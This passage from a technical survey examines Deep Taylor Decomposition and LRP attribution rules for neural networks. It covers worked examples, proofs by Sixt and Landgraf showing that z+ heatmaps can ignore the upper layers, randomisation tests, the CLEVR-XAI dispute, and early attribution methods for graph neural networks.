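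Occlusion scores an input by removing it. Setting the first input to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, and setting the second to zero raises it from 1 to 2, so the occlusion scores are $(1,-1)$. The $z^+$ rule matches the first score and LRP-0 matches the second. No conservative rule can match both, because its scores must add up to the output, which is 1, and the occlusion scores add up to 0.

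Bach and colleagues handled negative evidence with the $\alpha\beta$ rule. It distributes $\alpha$ times the relevance among the inputs with positive contributions and subtracts $\beta$ times the relevance from those with negative contributions, where $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Setting $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ gives the $z^+$ rule, which Samek and colleagues list as the only version with a DTD derivation. For other values, one can still find a direction $v$ that produces the scores, but the root may have negative coordinates, which ReLU activations cannot have.

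### Which rule to use

Montavon and colleagues choose the rule by the kind of input a layer receives. Sixt and Landgraf point out that this does not determine a unique rule. In the example, if the inputs are ReLU activations, the roots for $z^+$, $\gamma$ and LRP-0 are all admissible, but the second input's score ranges from 0 to $-1$ depending on the rule.

*Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (2016) proposes a different criterion, choosing the direction based on a model of how signal and noise combine in the data. In the example, suppose the first input is a signal $s$ plus some noise $n$, and the second is pure noise of twice the size, $2n$. The neuron then computes $2(s+n) - 2n = 2s$, so its negative weight only cancels the noise. The signal lies in the direction $(1,0)$, which gives the first input all the credit. If the second input were instead evidence against the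 class, a negative score would seem more sensible. The neuron is the same in both cases, so this criterion requires knowledge of the data as well as the network.

Samek and colleagues recommend different rules at different depths. They would use LRP-0 only in the top layers, because its distant root brings irrelevant factors into the explanation and it produces noisy scores in deep networks. LRP-$\varepsilon$ has a closer root and, in their experience, works well in the fully connected layers near the output. For convolutional layers, where they find it hard to separate the positive and negative effects of single pixels, they prefer rules that favour positive contributions, such as $\gamma$. These are practical recommendations more than consequences of the theory. According to Sixt and Landgraf, the 2019 overview advises users to ask people which kind of explanation they find most understandable.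 That might well produce helpful pictures, but people can find an explanation understandable even if it isn't faithful to the network.

### A different root for every neuron

Because each neuron has its own root, the scores for a whole network do not compare the input with any single alternative. Montavon and colleagues, in their tutorial, use a network that computes the larger of two non-negative inputs:

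$$\max(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac12\max(0,\,x_1-x_2) + \tfrac12\max(0,\,x_2-x_1) + \tfrac12\max(0,\,x_1+x_2).$$

At $(3,2)$ the three terms are 0.5, 0 and 2.5. The $z^+$ rule expands the neuron for $x_1 - x_2$ at the root $(2,2)$ and assigns all of the 0.5 to $x_1$. It expands the neuron for $x_1 + x_2$ at the root $(0,0)$ and assigns 1.5 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. The total scores are $(2,1)$, whereas gradient × input gives $(3,0)$.

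The tutorial uses this function to test continuity, the requirement that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. As the input crosses the line $x_1=x_2$, gradient × input abruptly shifts all the credit from $x_1$ to $x_2$, while the $z^+$ scores change smoothly, passing through an even split. However, the $z^+$ score for $x_2$ is 1 at $(3,2)$, although small changes to $x_2$ have no effect there and removing it leaves the output at 3. This credit is partly justified, because $x_2$ alone would still produce an output of 2 if $x_1$ were missing. But it doesn't mean the same thing as a score from a first-order expansion of the whole function.

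### From one layer to many

In the one-layer network, a hidden neuron's relevance is its activation, an explicit function of the inputs that DTD can expand. In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance depends on everything above it, including the relevance already propagated back from the output. Montavon and colleagues replace this dependence with a relevance model, a function that estimates a neuron's relevance from the activations in the layer below. This function is simple enough to decompose with the one-layer rules.

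One version is a small network trained for the purpose. To predict the relevance $R_k$ of neuron $k$ from the activations $x_i$ below it, it computes

$$\hat R_k = \sum_j \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i u_{ij} + d_j\Big), \qquad d_j \le 0,$$

where training adjusts the weights to minimise the mean squared error between $\hat R_k$ and $R_k$. The bias $d_j$ depends on the relevance in the layer above. If nothing relevant up there matches the feature that unit $j$ detects, the bias turns the unit off, and a feature can be present in the image without receiving any relevance. The model has the same form as the one-layer network, so the same rules apply. Conservation then holds only as well as the model fits, and a large network would need a great many such models.

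The other version requires no training. It assumes that the relevance of neuron $k$ is its activation times a positive, locally constant factor, $R_k = a_k c_k$. Multiplying the neuron's weights and bias by $c_k$ gives another ReLU neuron, whose output is $R_k$. The factor $c_k$ cancels from the numerator and denominator of the share formula, so every one-layer rule still applies unchanged.

For the argument to continue downwards, the relevance in the next layer must also have this form. Under the $z^+$ rule, $R_j = a_j c_j$ with

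$$c_j = \sum_k w_{jk}^+\;\frac{\max\big(0,\ \sum_{j'} a_{j'}w_{j'k}+b_k\big)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}w_{j'k}^+}\;c_k .$$

The tutorial argues that $c_j$ is approximately constant because its dependence on $a_j$ is "diluted by two nested sums". The fraction is the neuron's actual activation divided by what it would be if only the positive weights counted. Without negative weights or biases, the fraction is 1 for every active neuron, and $c_j$ is exactly constant.

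Negative weights make the factor vary. In the example neuron with weights $(2,-1)$ and $c_k = 1$, the formula gives $c_1 = 2 - a_2/a_1$ as long as the neuron is active. This is 1 at $(1,1)$. But the expansion one layer further down moves towards a point where $a_1$ is zero, and if $a_2$ stays at 1, $c_1$ falls to 0 by the time $a_1$ reaches 0.5. A single neuron is the worst case because no other neurons dilute the effect. With hundreds of neurons the changes may average out, but the argument doesn't bound what is left. Sixt and Landgraf accept that the factor could be locally constant if the root stays in the input's linear region, but note that nothing in the method keeps it there, and their later proofs and tests exploit this gap.

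For LRP-0, the assumption holds exactly inside a linear region. Because the rule's denominator includes the bias, the fraction is 1 for every active neuron, and $c_j$ is the sum of $w_{jk}c_k$ over the active neurons above. This is the chain rule, so $c_j$ is the derivative of the output with respect to $a_j$, and the pixel scores are gradient × input. The rule that satisfies the assumption best therefore relies on the noisy gradients that DTD was designed to avoid.

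The training-free method uses the $z^+$ rule in every layer except the lowest, which takes pixels as input and uses the $w^2$ or $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule. One forward and one backward pass produce the heatmap. According to the tutorial, this takes about three times as much computation as a forward pass for the $z^+$ rule and seven times as much for $z^{\mathcal B}$. The tutorial leaves open whether DTD extends to other components, such as normalisation layers and recurrent networks. Rules for attention layers came later.

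### Experiments on handwritten digits

Montavon and colleagues first tried the rules on the one-layer digit network from the previous section. Each input image shows a pair of handwritten MNIST digits in 28 × 56 pixels, with values from $-0.5$ for black to $1.5$ for white. They compared sensitivity analysis, expansion at the nearest root, and DTD with the $w^2$ and $z^{\mathcal B}$ rules. They inspected the heatmaps, plotted the sum of the pixel scores against the network's output to test conservation, and counted negative scores to test positivity.

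Both DTD rules passed both tests, unlike expansion at the nearest root. The $w^2$ heatmaps were blurred and slightly misaligned with the digits, as expected from a rule that ignores the pixel values. The $z^{\mathcal B}$ heatmaps were also blurred, but complete and well aligned.

The next experiment used a deeper network, with 400 neurons summed in groups of four into 100 units, and another 400 neurons above them summed into the output. With the extra layer, the heatmaps from sensitivity analysis and from a single expansion became noisier and less complete, while those from DTD hardly changed. The trained relevance model was nearly conservative, the training-free one was fully conservative, and their heatmaps looked about equally good. This suggests that training a relevance model gains little, at least with two layers.

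The two plots are weak evidence that the scores are right. The proofs already guarantee conservation and positivity for the one-layer network, so the plots mostly confirm that the code is correct, and a uniform heatmap could satisfy both properties too. It counts in DTD's favour that the relevance fell on the right digit and not on the distractor beside it, but Montavon and colleagues judged this by eye from a few examples. They did not measure how much relevance each digit received or remove pixels to see how the output changed.

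The 2018 tutorial ran a removal test on a convolutional network trained on single MNIST digits. It repeatedly blackened the 4 × 4 patch with the highest relevance and recorded how quickly the evidence for the correct digit fell, averaged over many images. LRP did better than sensitivity analysis and gradient × input, and the $\alpha\beta$ rule with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ did best of all the methods. The tutorial attributes this to the rule's negative scores, which mean that evidence against the class is removed last.

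This supports the backward pass more than the theory behind it, since $\alpha=2$ has no DTD derivation. Replacing patches with black also gives any method that places its relevance on the pen strokes an advantage over sensitivity analysis, whose scores are more scattered. The background of an MNIST digit is already black, so blackening a background patch changes nothing.

The same tutorial shows how strongly the parameters affect the heatmaps. With $\alpha=1$ there is no negative relevance, with $\alpha=2$ it makes up 5% of the total, and with $\alpha=3$ it makes up 30% and appears in seemingly random places. With gradient × input it makes up 38%. Montavon and colleagues consider this far more than the proportion of pixels that truly count against the digit, which seems plausible for clear handwriting, but they had no independent measurement of that proportion.

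### Experiments on photographs

Montavon and colleagues applied the training-free method to photographs, using two existing classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet, trained on data from the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). They left the networks unchanged, so they had to depart from the theory in places. The networks have positive biases, which DTD does not allow, so they treated these biases as extra neurons that absorb some of the relevance. They also skipped the normalisation layers in the backward pass.

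The test images came from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons, and the paper shows nine of them. The heatmaps generally cover the whole object, while sensitivity analysis concentrates on a few pixels. They highlight a shark's fin, a motorcycle's wheels and both frogs in a picture of two, and mostly leave out the grass and wood grain in the background. In a picture of overlapping sheep and one of a scooter in a busy street, much of the relevance goes to the background. Montavon and colleagues think that these scenes are difficult for the network as well as for the heatmap method. The experiment can't show whether the network relied on the background or whether it relied on the objects and the heatmaps are wrong.

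Montavon and colleagues compared DTD with older LRP rules, but not with a single expansion of the whole network, because a root search would have taken too much computation at this size. DTD's heatmaps looked similar across networks and datasets without tuning, while the best LRP parameters varied. The setting $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ worked well on CaffeNet but made the heatmaps too sparse on GoogleNet. However, LRP's heatmaps were sharper and assigned less relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. They also showed less of the grid pattern caused by the spacing of the first layer's filters. The researchers could not explain these advantages and left them to future work.

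Montavon et al. count the similarity of the CaffeNet and GoogleNet heatmaps as a strength, because it suggests that the method works regardless of architecture. But the two networks differ in structure and accuracy, and a faithful explanation should reflect any differences in what they rely on. The heatmaps could be similar because both networks use the same features, or because the $z^+$ rule produces much the same heatmap whatever the upper layers compute. The experiment did not alter the networks to find out which. Sixt and Landgraf report later evidence that some of these rules give the same heatmap even after the last layer's weights have been randomised.

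## Tests and proofs of faithfulness, 2016–2022

The photographs did not show whether a DTD heatmap depends on the network's upper layers at all. An LRP-0 heatmap does, because its scores in a ReLU network equal gradient × input by the chain rule. Sixt and Landgraf credit Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) with first noticing this equality, and cite Ancona and colleagues (2018) for a later account.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists a version of this result for LRP-$\varepsilon$ on networks without biases. The match is exact only as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. With a positive $\varepsilon$, some relevance is lost at each neuron. These losses compound along a path through the network, and the relevance carried by paths through weakly active neurons shrinks toward zero.

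LRP-0 has the gradient's noise and its sensitivity to every layer. The $z^+$ rule gives much smoother heatmaps but can lose this sensitivity.

### Why $z^+$ heatmaps can ignore the upper layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) examined eight methods that pass a modified signal back through the network, including DTD, LRP and Guided Backpropagation. It found that the explanations from all of them except DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, were independent of the parameters of later layers. This finding does not apply to every form of LRP, since LRP-0 is gradient × input and depends on every layer. The later paper by Sixt and Landgraf restricts the claim to certain LRP and DTD rules, and calls their explanations partially independent of the parameters.

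Their explanation uses matrices. The $z^+$ rule turns the relevance of one layer into that of the layer below by multiplying it by a matrix $M$ with entries

$$M_{ij} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}w_{i'j}^+}.$$

Each layer's matrix has no negative entries, and each of its columns adds up to 1. For a network with $n$ layers and relevance $r$ at the top, the heatmap is $M_1M_2\cdots M_n\,r$, with the layer nearest the pixels on the left. Adding a layer at the top multiplies $M_1\cdots M_n$ on the right by another such matrix, which replaces each column with a weighted average of the columns. Averaging cannot move the columns further apart, and if the layers mix their inputs enough, the columns become nearly identical, so the product is close to rank one. Any $r$ then gives nearly the same heatmap, apart from its overall scale.

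Repeated multiplication by a small positive matrix shows how fast this can happen:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^2=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^3=\begin{pmatrix}14&13\\13&14\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column, divided by its sum, goes from $(0.67, 0.33)$ to $(0.56, 0.44)$ to $(0.52, 0.48)$. The second column has the same entries in reverse order. Each multiplication shrinks the gap between the columns by a factor of three, and after ten the gap is less than 0.00002.

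The $z^+$ rule can also be described as a random walk. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes that the rule is identical to Excitation Backprop, which treats the backward pass as a Markov chain. A walker starts at the output and moves down through the layers, choosing each next neuron with a probability proportional to its positive contribution. The heatmap shows where such walkers end up. After enough steps, a walker's final position depends very little on where it started.

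Convergence alone does not make a heatmap wrong. In a network without biases whose weights really are the positive matrix above, the signal mixes just as thoroughly in the forward pass, and gradient × input gives the same heatmap as $z^+$. The $z^+$ rule fails when negative weights undo the mixing, because it leaves them out.

A network that merely copies its inputs can demonstrate this. Give each layer three neurons, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $s$, which start as $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$, with both inputs positive. Let every further layer compute

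$$a_1' = \max(0,\,2a_1+a_2-s),\qquad a_2' = \max(0,\,a_1+2a_2-s),\qquad s'=\max(0,\,s).$$

Since $s=a_1+a_2$, nothing changes from one layer to the next. If class A reads out the first neuron and class B the second, their scores are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$, however deep the network. At the input $(1,1)$ the $z^+$ rule gives these scores:

| Copying layers | Class A, whose output is $x_1$ | Class B, whose output is $x_2$ |
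|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(0.67,\,0.33)$ | $(0.33,\,0.67)$ |
| 2 | $(0.56,\,0.44)$ | $(0.44,\,0.56)$ |
| 3 | $(0.52,\,0.48)$ | $(0.48,\,0.52)$ |
| 10 | $(0.50,\,0.50)$ | $(0.50,\,0.50)$ |

Gradient × input and occlusion both give $(1,0)$ for A and $(0,1)$ for B at every depth. LRP-0 reaches the same result by assigning negative relevance to $s$, which cancels the relevance given to the wrong input. The $z^+$ rule never makes this correction, so an input with no effect on class A receives half the relevance.

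The root points explain what went wrong. With one copying layer, the first neuron receives $(a_1,a_2,s) = (1,1,2)$, and the $z^+$ root is $(0.67,0.67,2)$. The root has no negative entries, so it satisfies the DTD requirement for ReLU activations. But no input can produce it, because $s$ always equals $a_1+a_2$.

At the input $(3,1)$ the heatmap converges to shares of $(0.81,0.19)$ for both classes. Class B depends only on $x_2$, yet most of its credit goes to $x_1$, the larger input. In a picture, such a heatmap would look sensible because it would follow the bright parts of the object. The two heatmaps differ only in their total, which is 3 for A and 1 for B, and rescaling them for display removes this difference, as Sixt and Landgraf point out.

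### Randomising the weights

A direct test for this failure is to destroy what the network has learnt and draw the heatmap again. The cascading version, which *Playing the Network Backward* credits to Adebayo and colleagues (2018), replaces the trained weights with random numbers layer by layer and compares the heatmaps before and after. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot have depended on what the randomised layers had learnt.

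The $z^+$ rule already fails at the last layer. Sixt and colleagues attribute this to the convergence to rank one, which should also leave the heatmap unchanged when another class is explained. The same happens in the copying network, where reading out the second neuron instead of the first completely changes what the network computes but, with ten copying layers, moves less than 0.00002 of the credit.

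Passing the test does not establish faithfulness. Gradient × input responds to every layer, but it can still be too noisy to use or describe only a tiny neighbourhood of the input. The result of the test also depends on what one compares. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the distributions of whole paths through the network, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those that do not overlap. This distance separates trained from randomised networks even when their heatmaps look alike. In the copying network, every path for class A starts at the first neuron and every path for class B at the second, so the distance is 1 at any depth, while the heatmaps become indistinguishable. The backward pass therefore contains information about the upper layers, but adding up the paths for each pixel removes it.

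LRP's inventors had seen signs of the problem. Sixt and Landgraf note that the 2018 tutorial on DTD recommends using few fully connected layers, because with many, relevance can lose its connection to the predicted concept as it is propagated back toward the input. The tutorial presents this as advice on network design, but a method for explaining existing networks has to work with whatever layers they have.

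### What Sixt and Landgraf proved

The convergence argument shows that a particular rule misbehaves, but not whether DTD, the theory behind the rule, should have excluded it. This matters because people had cited the theory as a reason to trust the explanations. Holzinger and colleagues (2022), whom Sixt and Landgraf quote, name LRP's "theoretical underpinning" as one of its main advantages, and others had used DTD-based explanations to validate a model that assesses the well-being of laboratory mice. GNN-LRP, a later method for graphs, also relies on DTD.

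Sixt and Landgraf prove four propositions about the recursion in its general form, without assuming a particular rule. Each layer's relevance is the derivative of the relevance above it, taken at a root point $\tilde a$ and multiplied entry by entry by $a-\tilde a$. The root may differ between neurons and may depend on the input.

#### Roots have to stay in the linear region

Proposition 1 shows that expanding neuron by neuron does not escape the tiny linear regions of the whole network, although this was one motive for doing it. The region in which a layer's relevance is linear lies inside the linear region of the rest of the network, from that layer up to the output. At the lowest layer, this is the linear region of the whole network, so the recursion cannot choose its roots from a larger region.

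This is stricter than a single neuron needs, because it treats the relevance of a layer as one function. Consider

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)+\max(0,x-1)$$

at $x=2$, where the output is 3. The linear region of $f$ is $x>1$, and nowhere in it does the output fall below 1, so a single expansion inside the region can distribute at most 2 of the 3. DTD expands the first neuron at 0 and the second at 1, and distributes the full 3 without any error. The point 0 is outside the region of $f$, but the first neuron is linear all the way down to it. Sixt and Landgraf themselves say of the one-layer case that any point in a neuron's active half-space is valid.

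The proposition matters more in deeper networks, because neurons in higher layers can switch on or off between the input and the root, changing the factor that links a neuron's relevance to its activation.

#### Fixed roots give gradient × input

Proposition 2 extends the result for LRP-0. If the root of every layer stays where it is when the layer's input moves slightly, then

$$R(x) = R(\tilde x) + \nabla f(x)\odot(x-\tilde x),$$

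where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. With $\tilde x=0$ and no relevance at zero, this is gradient × input. The reason is that differentiating a relevance score with a fixed root leaves only the derivative from the layer above, since the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero inside a region. The derivatives multiply from layer to layer and become the gradient of the whole network.

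Using one fixed root per linear region makes the result as unstable as the gradient, whereas Montavon and colleagues had designed DTD to be more stable than the gradient. A fixed root is still a reasonable choice, since the theory allows the root to jump at region boundaries and computing it would take only one search per region. The proposition does not apply to the $w^2$ and $z^+$ rules, whose roots change whenever the input does.

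#### Moving roots can give anything

For such roots, Proposition 3 adds the derivative of the root itself to the formula. For two successive layers, the relevance contains the factor

$$\frac{\partial f_l(a_l)}{\partial a_{l,j}} - \frac{\partial \tilde a_{l,j}}{\partial a_l}\cdot\frac{\partial f_l(a_l)}{\partial a_l},$$

where $f_l$ is the layer that receives the activations $a_l$. The network determines the derivatives of $f_l$. The user determines how the root moves, and nothing in the theory restricts this as long as the root stays in the region. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that DTD can justify any explanation.

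Take a network that copies two positive inputs into two hidden neurons and outputs the first, so that $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. At the input $(1,1)$, expand the output at a hidden reference point whose first coordinate is

$$\tilde a_1 = 0.5 + k\,(a_2-1)$$

for some number $k$. At this input $\tilde a_1$ is 0.5 whatever $k$ is, and the first hidden neuron gets a relevance of $1-0.5=0.5$. But near this input the relevance is now

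$$R_1 = x_1 - 0.5 - k\,(x_2-1),$$

which depends on $x_2$. Expanding it at $\tilde x=(0.5,0.5)$ gives scores of $0.5$ for $x_1$ and $-0.5k$ for $x_2$. With $k=-4$, the network ignores $x_2$ and the explanation gives it four times as much credit as $x_1$. Any other score for $x_2$ is available by changing $k$.

This example uses a reference point where the output isn't zero, which the general definition allows. Requiring a true root would rule the example out, because the only root is $\tilde a_1=0$. But a neuron with several inputs has a plane of roots, so the requirement doesn't determine which one to use. The explanation of the copying network used true roots at every step and still gave credit to an input that had no effect.

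#### Smooth activations bring in higher derivatives

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, $\log(1+e^z)$, would remove the linear regions, so the root could be put anywhere, but higher derivatives would no longer be zero (Proposition 4). Each expansion differentiates a relevance score that already contains a derivative, so a network with $n$ layers would produce derivatives of order $n$. Sixt and Landgraf consider it unclear how such chains of derivatives behave. They add that the same terms appear in transformers and in LSTMs (a type of recurrent network), which are not piecewise linear either.

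### Where the roots fall in practice

The propositions would matter little if the standard rules gave good roots in practice. Sixt and Landgraf checked this on a network with ten inputs and three layers of ten ReLU neurons each, with random weights and, as DTD requires, biases of zero or below. They drew 1,000 random inputs on which the output exceeded 0.1, computed the root points explicitly, and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. If the gradients differ, the root and the input are in different linear regions.

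None of the four rules (LRP-0, $\gamma$, $w^2$ and $z^+$) kept all its roots in the input's region. With $\gamma=1$, only 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input. For 13.85% of them, the network's output at the root equalled its output at the input, and Sixt and Landgraf remark that such a point cannot explain the output.

Sixt and Landgraf left the network untrained because one counterexample is enough to show that the rules do not guarantee admissible roots. They expect larger networks to do worse because they have many more linear regions. That is plausible, but the experiment does not measure the failure rate for a trained network.

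The percentages could be too high or too low. Two points with equal gradients may not share a region, since the gradient may differ somewhere between them, so the 38.70% may be too high. But the test uses the gradient of the whole network, which can change at a root where the neuron's own expansion is still exact, so it may also miss valid roots. The published pseudocode also differs from the derivation. It moves from the input by the neuron's *relevance* divided by $w\cdot v$, whereas the derivation divides the neuron's *activation*. These usually differ below the top layer, so some of the tested points may not be the roots that the theory prescribes. The scores are the same either way, so their agreement with a standard software library (to within $10^{-8}$) doesn't show where the roots are.

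In response to evidence that roots can leave the locally linear region, *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) treats root selection as an optimisation problem. Better roots would reduce the error of each expansion, but they would not by themselves address Proposition 3, which assumes that every root is admissible.

### The dispute over CLEVR-XAI

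The best evidence for the $z^+$ rule comes from CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark that Arras and colleagues (2022) built from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects such as cubes and spheres, with questions about each picture. CLEVR-XAI has masks that mark the objects each question is about, which gives an independent standard that photographs lack. According to Sixt and Landgraf, Arras and colleagues found that $z^+$ heatmaps picked out the right objects particularly well. Arras and colleagues suggested that the convergence to rank one might matter mainly in networks with a very large number of layers.

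Sixt and Landgraf repeated the set-up with the same kind of model, a relation network, which they trained to an accuracy of 93.47% (Arras and colleagues reached 93.3%). They then compared 1,000 heatmaps for the correct answer with heatmaps for an incorrect answer from the same category, and with heatmaps for a different question about the same picture. They scaled all heatmaps to run from 0 to 1 and measured how much the pixels differed.

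Most pixels changed little in either comparison, but changing the question produced about ten times as many pixels with a difference close to 1 as changing the answer did. It also visibly moved the highlighted area to other objects, while the heatmaps looked the same after the answer was changed.

The difference comes from the architecture. The convolutional layers reduce the picture to a grid of 8 × 8 locations, and the relation network forms all $64\times 64=4{,}096$ pairs of them. It attaches a summary of the question to every pair before the next layers process the pairs. The question therefore affects the activations just above the convolutional layers, which influence where the $z^+$ rule sends relevance. The answer only determines which output neuron the backward pass starts from, and this choice no longer affects the relevance by the time it reaches the picture.

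Both findings can be true. The heatmaps locate the object the question is about, so someone who wants to know only that can use them, but they do not explain why the network answered "cube" rather than "sphere". Sixt and Landgraf warn that if someone retrained the final layers for a new task, or altered the model to predict spheres instead of cubes, the heatmap would not reflect the change.

Comparing the maps for different answers gives weaker evidence against the rule than the randomisation tests and the matrix argument do. Evidence for "cube" and evidence for "sphere" should both lie on the object, so even a faithful method might highlight the same place for both. Its maps should still differ in the details or in the signs of the scores, but $z^+$ has no negative scores. Choosing a different answer also tests only the weights of the last layer.

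### Mixing rules

One remedy is to use the $z^+$ rule only where it does little harm. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020) used it in the convolutional layers and LRP-0 in the fully connected layers above, and found that the heatmaps then changed with the class. Samek and colleagues recommended a similar combination, citing noise. Rank-one convergence is a better reason for it, since fully connected layers mix all their inputs, and LRP-0 keeps the negative contributions that undo this mixing.

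In a convolutional layer each neuron sees only a small patch, and distant parts of the image hardly mix. The product of the $z^+$ matrices therefore approaches rank one separately for each location. If the last convolutional layer has 64 locations, the heatmap is approximately

$$R \approx \sum_{k=1}^{64} r_k\,v_k,$$

where $v_k$ is a fixed pattern of pixels below location $k$ and $r_k$ is the relevance that LRP-0 assigns to this location. Only the numbers $r_k$ depend on the class. Sixt and Landgraf describe the result as a fixed map that the upper layers can brighten or darken on a grid of 8 × 8 cells. The fine detail inside a cell is the most convincing part of such a heatmap to look at, but it does not respond to the class.

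This is still a substantial improvement for finding which object in a photograph a class depends on. It works less well if the class depends on fine texture that only the later convolutional layers can distinguish, because the map is insensitive to those layers too. It also would not help in a network that mixes distant inputs early on.

### How much freedom a fixed rule leaves

The claim that DTD can justify any explanation applies to the theory before anyone chooses the roots. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks* (2016) explicitly treats the root point as a degree of freedom. Once a researcher fixes a rule for every layer, the weights and the input completely determine the heatmap. For example, the $z^+$ rule always gives the same wrong scores for the copying network.

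Between these extremes, the amount of freedom depends on the restrictions. The neuron with weights $(2,-1)$ and no bias, at the input $(1,1)$, has its roots on the line $2a_1=a_2$. Each root has the form $(t,2t)$ and gives the scores

$$(2-2t,\ \ 2t-1).$$

The scores always add up to the output of 1. If $t$ can be any number, the first input can have any score. Since ReLU activations cannot be negative, $t$ must be at least 0, which caps the first score at 2 but sets no lower limit. If the root also cannot increase any activation, then $2t$ cannot exceed 1, and the scores range from $(2,-1)$, the LRP-0 result, to $(1,0)$, the $z^+$ result.

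Sensible restrictions narrow the choice considerably, but for this neuron they still leave open whether the second input counts against the output or doesn't count at all. The same choice comes up in every layer. A researcher who tries many combinations and keeps the best-looking heatmap has largely chosen the explanation, even if every combination has a derivation. Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing a total among its contributors, avoid this problem because four axioms determine them uniquely. Sixt and Landgraf note that DTD has no comparable set of axioms.

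A rule can also be justified by a derivation that doesn't use root points. *Playing the Network Backward* obtains the whole $\alpha\beta$ family, including the versions with negative relevance that DTD never covered, from a game in which two players route the signal backwards. But the scores are the same, so $z^+$ heatmaps remain insensitive to the same layers as before.

### Conditions for a faithful first-order attribution

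For a single expansion of the whole network, a reference point in the input's linear region makes the total exact. It doesn't make each score exact. Take

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,\,x_1-x_2-0.5)$$

at the input $(2,2)$ with the reference $(1,1)$. Only the first neuron is active at either point, the gradient is $(1,1)$, and the scores of $(1,1)$ add up to the true difference of $4-2=2$. Changing $x_1$ alone to its reference value lowers the output to 3, as its score predicts. Changing $x_2$ alone lowers it only to 3.5, because at $(2,1)$ the second neuron switches on.

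A sufficient condition is that the linear region also contains every mixture of the two points, with some inputs at their actual values and the others at their reference values. If $w$ is the gradient in this region and $x^{\setminus S}$ is the input with the set $S$ replaced by reference values, then

$$f(x)-f(x^{\setminus S})=\sum_{i\in S} w_i\,(x_i-\tilde x_i)\quad\text{for every set } S.$$

The scores then satisfy sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$, and agree with any removal test that uses the same reference. Two inputs give only two mixtures to check, but a thousand inputs give too many to check them all. Replacing the inputs one at a time takes a thousand evaluations of the network and is enough to expose errors like the one above.

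Large changes to an image will usually break this condition, since they cross many boundaries. Methods that expand neuron by neuron accept this and replace one demanding condition by several local ones:

1. Each neuron must be active all the way from its actual input to its root, and the factor that connects its relevance to its activation must stay constant along the way.
2. The root must be a set of activations that some input to the network could produce. Being non-negative is not enough, as the copying network shows.
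3. The rule must keep negative contributions wherever they cancel positive ones, or the scores will credit inputs whose effects the network has removed.
4. The researcher must choose the rules before looking at the heatmap and report them along with the relevance that biases and constant terms absorb. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues more generally that an attribution has a meaning only relative to the assumptions behind it.

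Even if all four hold, each neuron may have a different root, so the scores still do not predict the effect of replacing particular inputs, which has to be measured on the network itself.

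## First-order expansions applied to graphs, 2019–2022

The node features enter a graph neural network only once, so an expansion in them works much as it does for an image. The adjacency matrix enters at every layer, and a first-order expansion in its weights goes wrong even on a graph with two nodes.

Give node A the feature 1 and node B the feature 2. Let the link between them (an edge, in the terms of this literature) have weight $a$, and let both self-connections have weight $c$. The network has two layers that only aggregate, without ReLUs or biases, and its output is the final feature of A:

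$$f = c\,(c+2a) + a\,(a+2c) = (c^2+a^2)\cdot 1 + 2ac\cdot 2 .$$

The brackets in the middle expression contain the features of A and B after the first layer. With $a=c=1$ the output is 6. The output is linear in the two features, so gradient × input gives scores of 2 to A and 4 to B, which sum to 6. Each score also equals the drop in output when the corresponding feature is set to zero, so removing B's feature lowers the output by 4.

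### Attributions to nodes

Early work on explaining GNNs mostly dealt with node features. In 2019, Pope, Kolouri and colleagues transferred several explanation methods from images to graphs in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*. These methods all score only nodes. Their networks had three graph convolution layers, an average over all nodes, and a linear classifier. Two of their five tasks used scene graphs, whose nodes are the objects in a photograph, to tell country from urban scenes and indoor from outdoor ones. The other three were to predict whether a molecule crosses the blood–brain barrier, inhibits the enzyme β-secretase, or activates the oestrogen receptor.

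The gradient method differentiates the class score with respect to each node's features, discards the negative entries and takes the length of the remaining vector. Class activation mapping (CAM) multiplies the node features after the last layer by the classifier's weights for the class. The evaluation measures included fidelity, the fall in accuracy after removing every node with a score above 0.01, and contrastivity, the share of highlighted nodes that differ between the two classes.

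The gradient had the highest or joint-highest fidelity on all five tasks, ranging from 0.19 to 0.53, compared with 0.11 to 0.36 for CAM. But the gradient's contrastivity was below 1% on every task, while CAM's was at least 99.99%. Pope and colleagues concluded that the gradient is unsuitable for explaining why a network chose one class over the other, and recommended Grad-CAM, which is the same as CAM for these networks.

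Neither result is strong evidence about gradients themselves. A node's gradient has one entry per feature, and some entries will almost always be positive for either class, so nearly every node gets a positive score for both. On the molecules, the gradient maps highlighted more than 99% of the atoms, so removing the highlighted atoms probably meant removing almost the whole molecule, which would almost certainly hurt accuracy. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of nodes for each method.

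CAM has a different problem, which is that a node's features after the last layer already contain information from its neighbours. In the two-node example, one can attribute the output to the node features at any of three stages:

| Features used | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 2 | 4 |
| After layer 1 | 3 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 6 | 0 |

In every row, the scores sum to the output. The last row gives B a score of zero because the output is A's final feature, even though two thirds of that feature came from B. Schnake and colleagues raise the same concern about the first row, because an attribution to the initial features may reflect only a node's importance in the first layer. They add that a node's score does not show whether the node matters by itself or through its connections.

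### Attributions to edge features

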